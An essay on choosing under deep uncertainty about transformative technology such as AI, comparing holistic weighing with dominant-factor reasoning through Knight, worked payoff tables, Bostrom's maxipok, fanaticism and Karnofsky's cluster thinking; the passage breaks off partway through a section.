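# Deciding about transformative technology under deep uncertainty: weighing many considerations or following one

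## What makes a decision deeply uncertain?

A decision is deeply uncertain when the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how the possible actions lead to results, how likely those results are, or how good they would be. Such decisions come up in climate policy, defence and infrastructure planning. They are especially hard when they concern transformative technology, meaning technology that could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual present-day candidate.

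Economists and philosophers have a standard method for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. They list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability, and pick the option with the best average result. The method works well for insurance and roulette, but it is less reliable when nobody can defend the probabilities. Decision-makers can then respond in two broad ways. Under holistic weighing, they let all the major considerations count, and none can settle the matter alone by default. Under a dominant-factor approach, one consideration decides, and they ignore the others, find them outweighed, or use them only to break ties. Which response makes more sense depends a good deal on the kind of uncertainty they face.

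### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The basic vocabulary comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which later writers call Knightian. Whether people can measure it depends on whether they can group the case at hand with others like it. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn down, but it has records of many similar houses, and its actuaries can use the share that burned to turn unpredictable losses into a fixed cost. A manufacturer wondering whether to enlarge his factory has no such records, because too few cases are similar to his. Knight thought it meaningless to speak of calculating the probability that the manufacturer's judgment is wrong.

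Probabilities therefore differ in where they come from. The odds on a fair die follow from general principles, since its faces are equally likely. The odds of a house fire come from counting past fires. An estimate such as the manufacturer's has neither kind of support, because there is no valid basis for classifying the case.

Knight did not treat the boundary between risk and uncertainty as sharp. No case is wholly unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough likeness can group it with other cases. One could, for instance, count how many factory extensions had succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. A forecaster who wants a track record for a new technology has the same difficulty, and will get very different odds of disaster by grouping it with the steam engine than with nuclear weapons.

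A serious objection to the distinction, much of which Knight stated himself, is that people without measured odds still have to act, and they act as if they had odds in mind. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as though the chance of red were 50 per cent, just as someone who has counted three red balls for every black one bets as though it were 75 per cent. In a single case, Knight wrote, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. If that is right, a decision-maker can write down her best guess at the odds and calculate as usual.

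Knight himself qualified this point. People's actions depend on their confidence in an estimate as well as on the estimate itself. The bettor who has not counted the balls has a good reason to look into the urn before staking much, because one look could change her estimate completely. People also count on later decisions to make up for a mistake in the current one, but Knight made an exception for a choice on which someone's whole fortune or life depends. A society introducing a transformative technology may be in a similar position, with no later chance to recover the loss.

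### From unknown odds to deep uncertainty

Knightian uncertainty concerns only the odds. The bettor at the urn may know how the draw works and what she would like to win. Under deep uncertainty, those can be unclear too. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the conceptual model that describes the forces at work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) notes that decision-makers may also be unsure which actions are open to them, now or later, and lists the regulation of new technologies among the typical cases.

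The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance. If two ministries hold firm but conflicting views of what a technology will do, the government's decision is still deeply uncertain when it has no accepted way of choosing between those views. More research can reduce ignorance, but it will not by itself reconcile people who want different things.

Lempert and colleagues accept that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for choice when its assumptions hold, but they argue that these assumptions fail over long horizons. Everyone in a policy dispute knows which assumptions favor which policies, so each camp will then pick the probabilities that support the position it already holds. Their alternative, Robust Decision Making, tests policies against many possible futures. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argued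 that expert advice built on predictions can undermine trust under such conditions.

The charge is fair when someone presents a guess as a finding. It has less force against a single decision-maker who is open about the number being her own estimate, and Lempert and colleagues grant that one person might become confident in a particular set of odds. They also grant that evidence can narrow a dispute. Climate scientists, for example, might agree closely enough on how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases to convince any reasonable party. But evidence cannot pin down every probability this way, and they give as an example the chance that some new technology will substantially lower the cost of cutting emissions.

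### Why technology without precedent is a hard case

Modellers earn trust by repeatedly comparing their predictions with what happened. They can't do this for the long-run effects of a technology that nobody has used yet, because there are no outcomes to compare. No test can establish how the model should be structured, or rule out that its builders omitted the factor that will matter most. This is why Lempert and colleagues name radical technological innovation as something that could dominate future outcomes and whose likelihood no one can know.

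AI already presents a version of the problem. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that developers can predict fairly well how a model's error on its training task will fall as they add computing power, data and size, because the error follows a regular curve. But they cannot tell from the curve which practical tasks the finished system will be able to perform. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, could learn new tasks from a few demonstrations, which smaller models of similar design could not do. Experts outside the laboratories have also misjudged what AI would be able to do. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to resist AI for at least several years, but the paper reports that an OpenAI model had solved over a quarter of them by early 2025.

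The probabilities are no better understood than the models. An insurer that cannot predict whether a particular house will burn can pool the risk across many houses, but this works only if they do not all burn together. Companies build many different products on the same underlying AI model, so a defect in it can spread to all of them, and Kolt and colleagues warn that the resulting failures may be correlated. A thousand uneventful deployments are then weaker evidence of safety than a thousand independent trials would be.

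People also disagree about what AI is. Some researchers treat it as a highly consequential product or service, while others treat it as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks. A regulator who holds the product view will want to know how often the system fails its users. Someone who expects a transformation will care more about who holds power afterwards, and may consider a low failure rate nearly irrelevant. They differ over how to model the problem and which outcomes to value, so agreeing on the odds would not resolve their disagreement.

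More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), they judged the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain" even as evidence about its effects accumulated. The summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), includes a slowdown or plateau among the possible paths to 2030.

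Not every decision about AI is deeply uncertain. A hospital choosing between two programs for reading scans can test both on scans from thousands of past patients whose diagnoses it knows. This choice is close to risk in Knight's sense, and ordinary methods suit it.

### An example: permit, stage or wait

Suppose a government can permit a new technology now, approve it in stages, or wait. How well each of these options turns out depends on the state of the world, which the government does not control. In this invented example, there are three possible states: the technology is harmless, harmful but correctable, or catastrophic unless someone takes precautions. Each pairing of an option with a state has a payoff, a number in arbitrary units for how good or bad the result would be.

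| Option | Harmless | Harmful but correctable | Catastrophic without precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 100 | 20 | −100 |
| Approve in stages | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If the three states have odds of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected value of permitting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100), which comes to 56. The same sum for the other options, and for a more pessimistic set of odds, gives these results:

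| Odds of the three states | Permit now | Approve in stages | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 56 | 52 | 9.5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 36 | 43 | 9 |

Moving a tenth of the probability from harmless to catastrophic changes the best option from permitting to staging. Lempert and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses probabilities in a long-term analysis work out how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. With the middle state fixed at 0.3, staging overtakes permitting once the chance of catastrophe passes about 0.14, and few people could defend an estimate of 0.10 against one of 0.14 for a technology that has no precedent. Waiting overtakes staging only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.6, so people can disagree widely about the odds and still reject waiting.

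The government could agree on the odds and still be unable to decide, because a dispute over values or over the model can change the result as easily as a dispute over probabilities. With the original odds of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one party might value the outcomes differently and think a catastrophe under immediate permission would be twice as bad, at −200. Permitting then falls to 46 and staging wins. Or some engineers might dispute the model because they believe the dangerous behaviour would not appear until the technology was in full use. Staging would then catch nothing, so its catastrophic payoff should also be −100. That lowers staging to 44 under the original odds, and permitting wins even under the pessimistic odds, by 36 to 27.

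A table like this also requires someone to have thought of every relevant option and state. Helgeson observes that much of the applied work on deep uncertainty deals with this earlier stage, when analysts decide what goes into the rows and columns. A few broad states are easier to attach probabilities to, but each covers very different outcomes. "Harmful but correctable" might mean a product recall or ten years of unemployment, and a single payoff of 20 has to stand for both. Finer states would separate these outcomes but require more probabilities that nobody can support. Some events will be missing altogether. Knight allowed for occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment.

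### How one factor comes to decide

A single consideration can take over a decision in at least four ways, and they call for different defences.

The magnitude of a catastrophe may swamp a calculation. Suppose the government's analysts revise the catastrophic payoff of permitting the technology from −100 to −1,000,000. Even at a probability of one in a thousand, that payoff contributes −1,000 to the expected value, ten times the most that permitting could gain. This result comes from multiplying the payoff by its probability, without any rule that avoiding catastrophe takes priority, so a small enough probability would undo it.

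A factor may instead have a veto or a fixed priority. Parliament might forbid any option that could lose more than 50. That rules out granting permission now, whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two or one in a billion. Staging and waiting remain, and the government can compare them on other grounds. Under a fixed priority, officials rank the options on safety and consider economic benefit only where two options tie.

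A decision-maker may also consult only one cue. A minister who looks only at what happens if the technology proves harmless will permit it, because permitting scores 100 and the other options score 70 and 10. The other columns might have changed her mind, but she may have a reasonable excuse for ignoring them, such as lack of time or a belief that the extra information is mostly noise.

Finally, the worst case may decide. The lowest payoffs are −100 for permitting, −20 for staging and 5 for waiting, so a government that judges each option by its worst result will wait. As Helgeson notes, this rule needs no probabilities. It does need a complete enough list of states, since a worse outcome that nobody wrote down cannot affect the choice. (Decision theorists use "dominance" for something else, the case in which one option does at least as well as another in every state and better in some. No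 option in the table dominates another in that sense.)

An objection to one of these routes may not apply to the others. Distrust of very small probabilities is a reason to object to swamping, but not to the worst-case rule, which doesn't use them. Someone who objects to the veto because the limit of 50 seems arbitrary can still accept a calculation in which catastrophe happens to outweigh everything else.

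The difference between holistic weighing and the dominant-factor approach is whether plausible changes in considerations other than the largest one could still alter the choice. Holistic weighing doesn't have to be informal, since an expected-value calculation can also let every entry in the table count. It does so at the original odds and payoffs, where raising the payoff of staging in the correctable state from 40 to 60 makes staging the better choice, by 58 to 56, with the catastrophic column unchanged. But if one entry is −1,000,000, that entry alone determines the result of the same formula. A separate question is how many models the numbers come from. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts "sequence thinking", which relies on one chain of best guesses, with "cluster thinking", which draws on several models.

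A wide inquiry does not guarantee a holistic decision. A commission might spend a year taking evidence on jobs, growth, security and public opinion, then advise against the technology because it fails a single safety condition. That is a dominant-factor decision, even if the commission needed the whole survey to learn which condition mattered. A committee that uses no figures can also make a dominant-factor decision, if its members vote because of one vivid fear while believing they have weighed everything.

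## Should the consideration with the largest stakes decide?

A simple argument for letting the largest stakes decide is that if the values of outcomes add up, and the most extreme outcome is not vanishingly unlikely, that outcome will account for most of the expected value. Someone who also works through the smaller considerations will usually take longer to reach the same answer, and may reach a worse one if she gives them more weight than their size justifies.

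Take the government that can permit a technology, approve it in stages or wait, and suppose again that a catastrophe under immediate permission counts as −1,000,000 instead of −100. To keep the sum short, set the probability of the middle state to zero, so that the technology is either harmless or catastrophic, and call the probability of catastrophe p. The expected values are then:

- Permit now: 100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p
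- Approve in stages: 70(1 − p) − 20p

Staging is the better choice once p exceeds 30 divided by 1,000,010, or about 3 in 100,000. With the original payoff of −100, p would have to exceed 27 per cent. The lower threshold has the advantage that officials who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent can now agree on staging with colleagues who put it at 40 per cent. They don't need good estimates of the economic benefits either, since doubling the value of permitting a harmless technology to 200 raises the threshold only to about 13 in 100,000.

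The same large number can also make staging the wrong choice. The payoff of −20 is correct only if staged approval always catches the danger in time. If it fails once in a hundred cases, and each failure has the full payoff of −1,000,000, the expected payoff of staging in the catastrophic case is about −10,000. Waiting is then better than staging once p exceeds roughly 0.6 per cent, rather than 70 per cent. When the stakes are this high, officials need to know the safeguard's failure rate more than almost anything else.

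### Astronomical waste and maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) put numbers on an argument of this form in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated how many lives an advanced civilisation could sustain in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these assumptions, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also counted only biological humans, at 10¹⁰ per star, and still found a loss of more than 10¹³ possible lives a second.

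Bostrom concluded from these figures that safety matters more than speed, even though they seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. A civilisation that destroys itself loses all of those lives, while one that develops late loses only a few. If the future is worth the same amount each year for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of its value, and so does one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom judged that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People could realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so on this reckoning reducing the risk always takes priority over avoiding delay.

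The argument works only if good lives that would not otherwise exist add value to the world, and don't count for much less because they are numerous or far in the future. Settling space must also be feasible, and the lives there worth living. People today must be able to change the probability of settling space, and they must choose by expected value. Bostrom thinks some of these premises can be relaxed, since it's enough if one significant part of what matters adds up in this way, and some discounting of the future doesn't undermine the argument. Steady discounting does undermine it, because at 1 per cent a year, a benefit ten thousand years away shrinks by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

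People most often reject the premise about additional lives. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom estimated that each person alive would lose about 40 years on average, which makes extinction comparable to world poverty or disease and no longer the dominant concern. He added that if people alive today have even a 1 per cent chance of living to benefit from advanced technology, holders of this view have a strong reason to want it soon as well as safely. He returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

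Bostrom later condensed the argument into a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he described maxipok as "at best, a rule of thumb". He acknowledged that it could give the wrong answer if some futures were far worse than extinction, or if people could shift civilisation onto a slightly better course.

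### Are all surviving futures equally good?

That last exception may be large enough to undo the rule. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it, with 0 marking what happens by default and 1 what happens if they act. The change in expected value is

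(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from improving the futures in which catastrophe is avoided. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the left-hand term.

In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for the rest of time. If the default future is worth 100, forming the government gains 1 through safety and loses 5 through a worse future. Under Maxipok, forming it would still be right. But if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, the gain would be 10 and the loss 5, so forming the government would be right even when both effects are counted.

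Maxipok is safe only if the right-hand term is always small. It would be if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and no one could produce futures in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. They quote Bostrom, who finds it plausible because extinction is more or less all or nothing and a good enough civilisation might approach the best possible one over time.

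They doubt that it would. A dictator with permanently secure power could learn what is morally good and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out. Space might also end up divided among groups with different values, with, say, a third of its resources put to good use and the rest wasted. The second point is hard to answer because it holds even if every well-governed society converges on the same ideal.

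Maxipok could also be defended on the grounds that dictatorships, constitutions and moral movements all fade over billions of years, and only extinction lasts. MacAskill and Assadi answer that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, might enforce a constitution indefinitely, since digital agents can copy themselves exactly and check the copies for drift. They also suggest that star systems may be easy to defend, so whoever settles one could keep it. They think this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. No track record supports either their estimate or the confidence that the effects of everything short of extinction will fade, yet maxipok depends on something close to that confidence.

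A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post presenting the argument, replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-run effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so maxipok would already cover them as existential catastrophes. The commenter granted exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't. The reply fits Bostrom's definition, which includes drastic losses other than extinction, but it makes the rule harder to use. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom asked for goals that people can see from afar, meaning that they can tell whether a given action brings the goal closer. People can often tell whether an action makes extinction less likely. If the goal also includes avoiding every constitution or settlement that would waste most of the future, they have to judge how good each would be over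 billions of years, which the rule was meant to spare them.

Both sides still let the far future dominate the decision, but they disagree about which feature of it matters most. MacAskill and Assadi want to broaden the priority from existential risk to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. An earlier series of essays from Forethought, introduced in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* (2025), multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future given survival. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the surviving futures are on average a tenth as good as the best one. Removing every risk to survival raises the product from 0.08 to 0.10, while doubling the quality of the surviving futures raises it to 0.16. But it is unclear whether anyone knows how to double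 their quality, so the case for working on survival first still looks fairly strong to anyone who can name a concrete risk and a way to reduce it.

### Crucial considerations

"Astronomical Waste" first counts the lives lost every second, which seems to make speed the dominant factor, but then argues that the risk of losing everything matters more. Bostrom calls a consideration that can cause such a reversal a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, or at least call for a major change of direction. In his 2014 talk, he gives the example of a hiker who is adjusting her course and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. Her adjustments are now worthless because they all relied on the needle.

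Considerations of this kind can form a long series, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. In his example, a citizen decides to vote because one candidate is better. She then thinks that one vote almost never changes a result, so she should stay at home. But millions of lives depend on who wins, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding the election may justify the trip. Then again, her vote can matter only if the election is close, and a close result suggests either that the candidates are about equally good or that voters are poor judges of them. She believes that she judges better than most voters, but most people believe that about themselves. Bostrom ends the example there only because he has run out of energy.

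His other ladder is about whether governments should fund nanotechnology. Each step is reasonable on its own, but nearly every one reverses the advice before it. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine and clean energy, so governments should fund it. But it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps they should not. If it is possible, though, someone will build it eventually, and it would be better for responsible people to get there first. They are already ahead, however, and more money would only shorten the time left to prepare. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a lower base, takes longer to finish and leaves more time for preparation, so it would be better to start at once. On the other hand, superintelligence might remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology would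 not remove the dangers of superintelligence, so it would be better to hold nanotechnology back. Finally, people who oppose the funding may lose the goodwill of the scientists they hope to influence.

The ladders are a good reason to look for the decisive consideration, since weighing ten minor factors carefully is wasted effort if an eleventh determines whether the project does good or harm. They are an equally good reason to be cautious about acting on the latest consideration found. Someone who has reversed her view four times should expect that a fifth argument may reverse it again. Bostrom suspects that such reversals happen mostly to people with very large aims. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have learned from the results, but nobody has had any feedback on attempts to improve the next billion years.

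He offers several remedies but says he has no crisp answer. He suggests that people avoid hasty action, especially when they can't undo it, and invest in analysis to find the considerations they are missing. They should also give some weight to other moral theories and to nearer, more manageable goals. He recommends building up society's ability to deliberate wisely, which looks useful whatever conclusion people eventually reach. He also advises assuming that a new argument changes the expected value of a policy by less than it first appears to.

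To put the last remedy in numbers, suppose a new argument lowers a policy's estimated value from 50 to −50, and experience suggests a 40 per cent chance that some further argument will restore the original figure. The expected value is then 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 50 = −10. The policy still looks bad, but the case against it is a fifth as strong as it seemed and may no longer justify giving up something irreplaceable. However, the 40 per cent is a guess, and the advice to avoid irreversible steps is little help when delay can't be undone either, as when a rival may act first.

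### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

So far the argument has assumed that the probability of the extreme outcome is not minute. Without that assumption, it leads to much stranger conclusions. In Pascal's mugging, the subject of a short 2009 paper by Bostrom, an unarmed man asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the man will deliver. If the wallet is worth 100, handing it over has the higher expected value whenever the promised reward is worth more than 100 trillion, and the mugger can promise as much as he needs to.

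The obvious answer is that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability may fall faster than the reward grows. (Karnofsky himself replies that an estimate with so little support should hardly shift one's prior expectations.) This answer may well be enough to deal with actual muggers, but it doesn't settle what to do when a tiny probability is well founded.

Fanaticism is the view that any nonzero chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome's value, though finite, is large enough. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be is committed to this view. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill rank fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, the view that the long-run effects of our most important decisions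 matter most.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering further swaps. Each one multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

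She has three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must take one of them:

- Recklessness: she accepts that the last ticket really is better than the first. This is close to fanaticism.
- Timidity: she refuses some trade along the way, and would refuse it however large the reward, to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
- Non-transitivity: she holds that each ticket is better than the one before it, but denies that the last is better than the first.

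Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts the fanatical conclusion. Its main case is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the physics feels wrong, but he points to studies in which people ignored probabilities they should have taken seriously. In one, many respondents rated an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

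These studies are good evidence that people wrongly round 1 per cent down to zero, but much weaker evidence about one in a trillion, where rounding down may be sensible. Wilkinson argues more convincingly that people who reject fanaticism may have to let events they can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt, determine which of two options is better today. He also answers the objection that nobody lives long enough for such long shots to succeed. He argues that many people make moral decisions, and with enough of them the rare successes will make up for the failures. But for odds like the one in 10¹⁰⁰ he considers, humanity will never make nearly enough decisions, so he has to appeal to the possibility that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers.

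Recklessness has problems that don't depend on intuitions about long shots. Consider the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever someone won, she would want to trade it for another go. The gamble is therefore better than each of its possible results, which is very hard to make sense of. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either has this consequence or breaks the even more basic rule that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. Reckless people would also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite good, as Pascal did when he argued for belief in God.

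### Limiting value or ignoring small chances

There are two main ways to keep expected value and avoid fanaticism. One is to bound utility, which means treating the value of outcomes as if it can approach a ceiling but never pass it. If the ceiling is 1,000 units, a one-in-a-trillion chance can never add more than a billionth of a unit, however large a reward the mugger promises.

The ceiling makes the value of an act depend on how much good already exists. If life has gone wonderfully in distant galaxies, the world may already be near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this not credible. They also compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour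 and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in happy life, even though the chance of heads is one in two.

A ceiling on how good the future can be also limits the loss when a catastrophe prevents a good future. But if a catastrophe is bad because it causes suffering, limiting its badness requires a floor as well. MacAskill and Assadi argue that a floor is implausible, since a world of extreme suffering seems about ten times worse when ten times as many beings live in it. With a ceiling and no floor, the worst futures can dominate every decision, and even a tiny chance of them could make human survival look bad on balance.

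The other response is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. The simplest version fails because people can divide any outcome into more specific, less probable ones. "Ten more happy years" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go is extremely unlikely, and a person who ignored all of them would see no value in the years. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks a prospect's results from worst to best and uses the extremes only to break ties.

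Tail discounting still makes decisions depend too heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a person will ignore an enormous prize at slightly worse odds but give up any certain good for a large enough prize at slightly better odds. Any fixed threshold also causes problems when many people apply it separately. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and each of a thousand companies runs an independent risk of one in 20,000 of causing the same disaster. Each may ignore its own risk, yet together they have nearly a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster. A regulator can avoid this by applying the threshold to the industry as a whole, but then needs a rule for which risks to count together.

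### When the probability is ten per cent

Much of this difficulty disappears when the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The table gives the payoff of a catastrophe under permission at which staging becomes the better option in the earlier choice between permitting and staging, with the middle state at zero.

| Probability of catastrophe | Staging wins if the catastrophe is worse than about |
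|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −290 |
| 1 per cent | −3,000 |
| One in a million | −30 million |
| One in a trillion | −30 trillion |

A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to decide the question if the catastrophe would be at least about three times as bad as a harmless technology would be good. Reaching that ratio doesn't require counting lives in other galaxies. The probability is also far above any threshold that a sensible person would use for ignoring small chances, and Beckstead and Thomas note that tail discounting generally agrees with expected value in the middle range. A ceiling on value would matter only if it were very low. Someone who rejects fanaticism completely can therefore let a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe decide without falling for Pascal's mugging.

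Bounded utility still has one drawback at 10 per cent, as the coin toss suggests. A ceiling low enough to affect decisions could lead someone to treat the loss of all future generations as hardly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. People who already hold a person-affecting view may accept that, but others will see it as a reason to reject the ceiling.

The probability that matters for a choice is the amount by which the choice changes the risk. A national licensing rule might cut a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent, in which case ordinary expected-value reasoning applies. A single donor might change the same risk by one part in a trillion, and she faces the problem of fanaticism again, even though the danger itself is far from remote. Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing relies on expected value at these tiny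 probabilities. His argument is therefore much safer for governments and large developers than for individuals with minute influence.

Other problems are equally serious at any probability, including 10 per cent. The figure may be impossible to defend, and in the extreme case, which philosophers call cluelessness, nobody can even say whether an action does more good than harm in the long run. The next crucial consideration to be discovered may reverse the advice. Both options may also risk catastrophe. Suppose permitting the technology carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000,000, and waiting carries a 9.9 per cent chance of the same loss because a careless rival may build it first. The difference of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to an expected loss of 1,000, ten times the whole benefit of a harmless technology. The largest stakes still decide, but the decision depends on a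 difference between two estimates that is much smaller than the likely error in either.

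## How can several models be combined so that none dominates?

When a decision depends on estimates that could easily be wrong, one remedy is to prevent any single estimate from settling it. Karnofsky developed a version of this at GiveWell, which has to compare charities as different as a vaccination programme and a research institute. He described two styles of reasoning informally, then proposed a formula for combining estimates that deserve different amounts of trust. The formula is easier to test than the informal description, but it limits the influence of extreme arguments less reliably than readers of the description would expect.

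### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky defines sequence thinking as deciding by a single model of the world. The decision-maker breaks the question into parts, makes her best guess about each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs these conclusions against each other. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a crude generalization such as "plans like this have usually gone badly".

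His example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonises space.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For Charity A, she starts with the cost of a vaccination and how much it reduces a child's risk of death. She halves the result in case the evidence is too optimistic, then halves it again for doubts about the organisation. For Charity B, she guesses how much it improves the odds of colonisation and how many lives colonisation is worth. She then cuts the result successively by 95 per cent because it is so speculative, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts prefer Charity A, and 95 per cent because charities like A have a better record. These cuts leave a quarter of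 A's original figure and 1/8,000 of B's. Charity B still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times A's, and anyone who counts future lives as Bostrom does can easily get a much larger ratio.

A cluster thinker may also do both calculations. She treats the result for Charity A as a major point in its favour, because it is unlikely to be badly wrong. The higher figure for Charity B counts only slightly in B's favour, because she has little confidence in it. Expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation all favour A, and she is fairly confident about each of them, so she chooses A.

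The two donors consider the same facts, and both use expected values. They differ in how much they let a large but doubtful estimate affect the decision. Karnofsky says that cluster thinkers "sandbox" an uncertain perspective, capping its influence whatever it implies. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. The cap depends on how stable the estimate is, meaning how unlikely it is to change much with more information. (Karnofsky calls this "robustness", a word that policy analysts use for something else.) A very stable calculation, like many in engineering, settles the decision in either style of thinking.

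Karnofsky also associates cluster thinking with "regression to normality", the idea that the stranger an argument's practical implications are, the more stable its support must be before anyone acts on it. One way to apply this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" among the perspectives being combined.

Part of the gap between the two charities may come from uneven accounting. Carl Shulman, commenting on Karnofsky's post, pointed out that enormous ratios often appear when someone considers the largest possible gains for one cause but not for the other. A donor who counts effects on future generations for space research should also count them for vaccination. Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the figures closer, but he thought guesses about such distant effects could still outweigh everything else in the calculation.

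### Why cap a doubtful argument?

Karnofsky's first argument is that one bad guess can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival, with ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the right figure for one of them is 1 in 100,000, the chance that all ten hold is at least 50,000 times smaller than he calculated. Leaving out an eleventh, very unlikely condition would cause a similar error. Karnofsky thinks such errors usually make unusual plans look better than they are. That's plausible for a plan that needs every step to work, but an analyst who overlooks other ways for a plan to succeed will make it look worse than it is.

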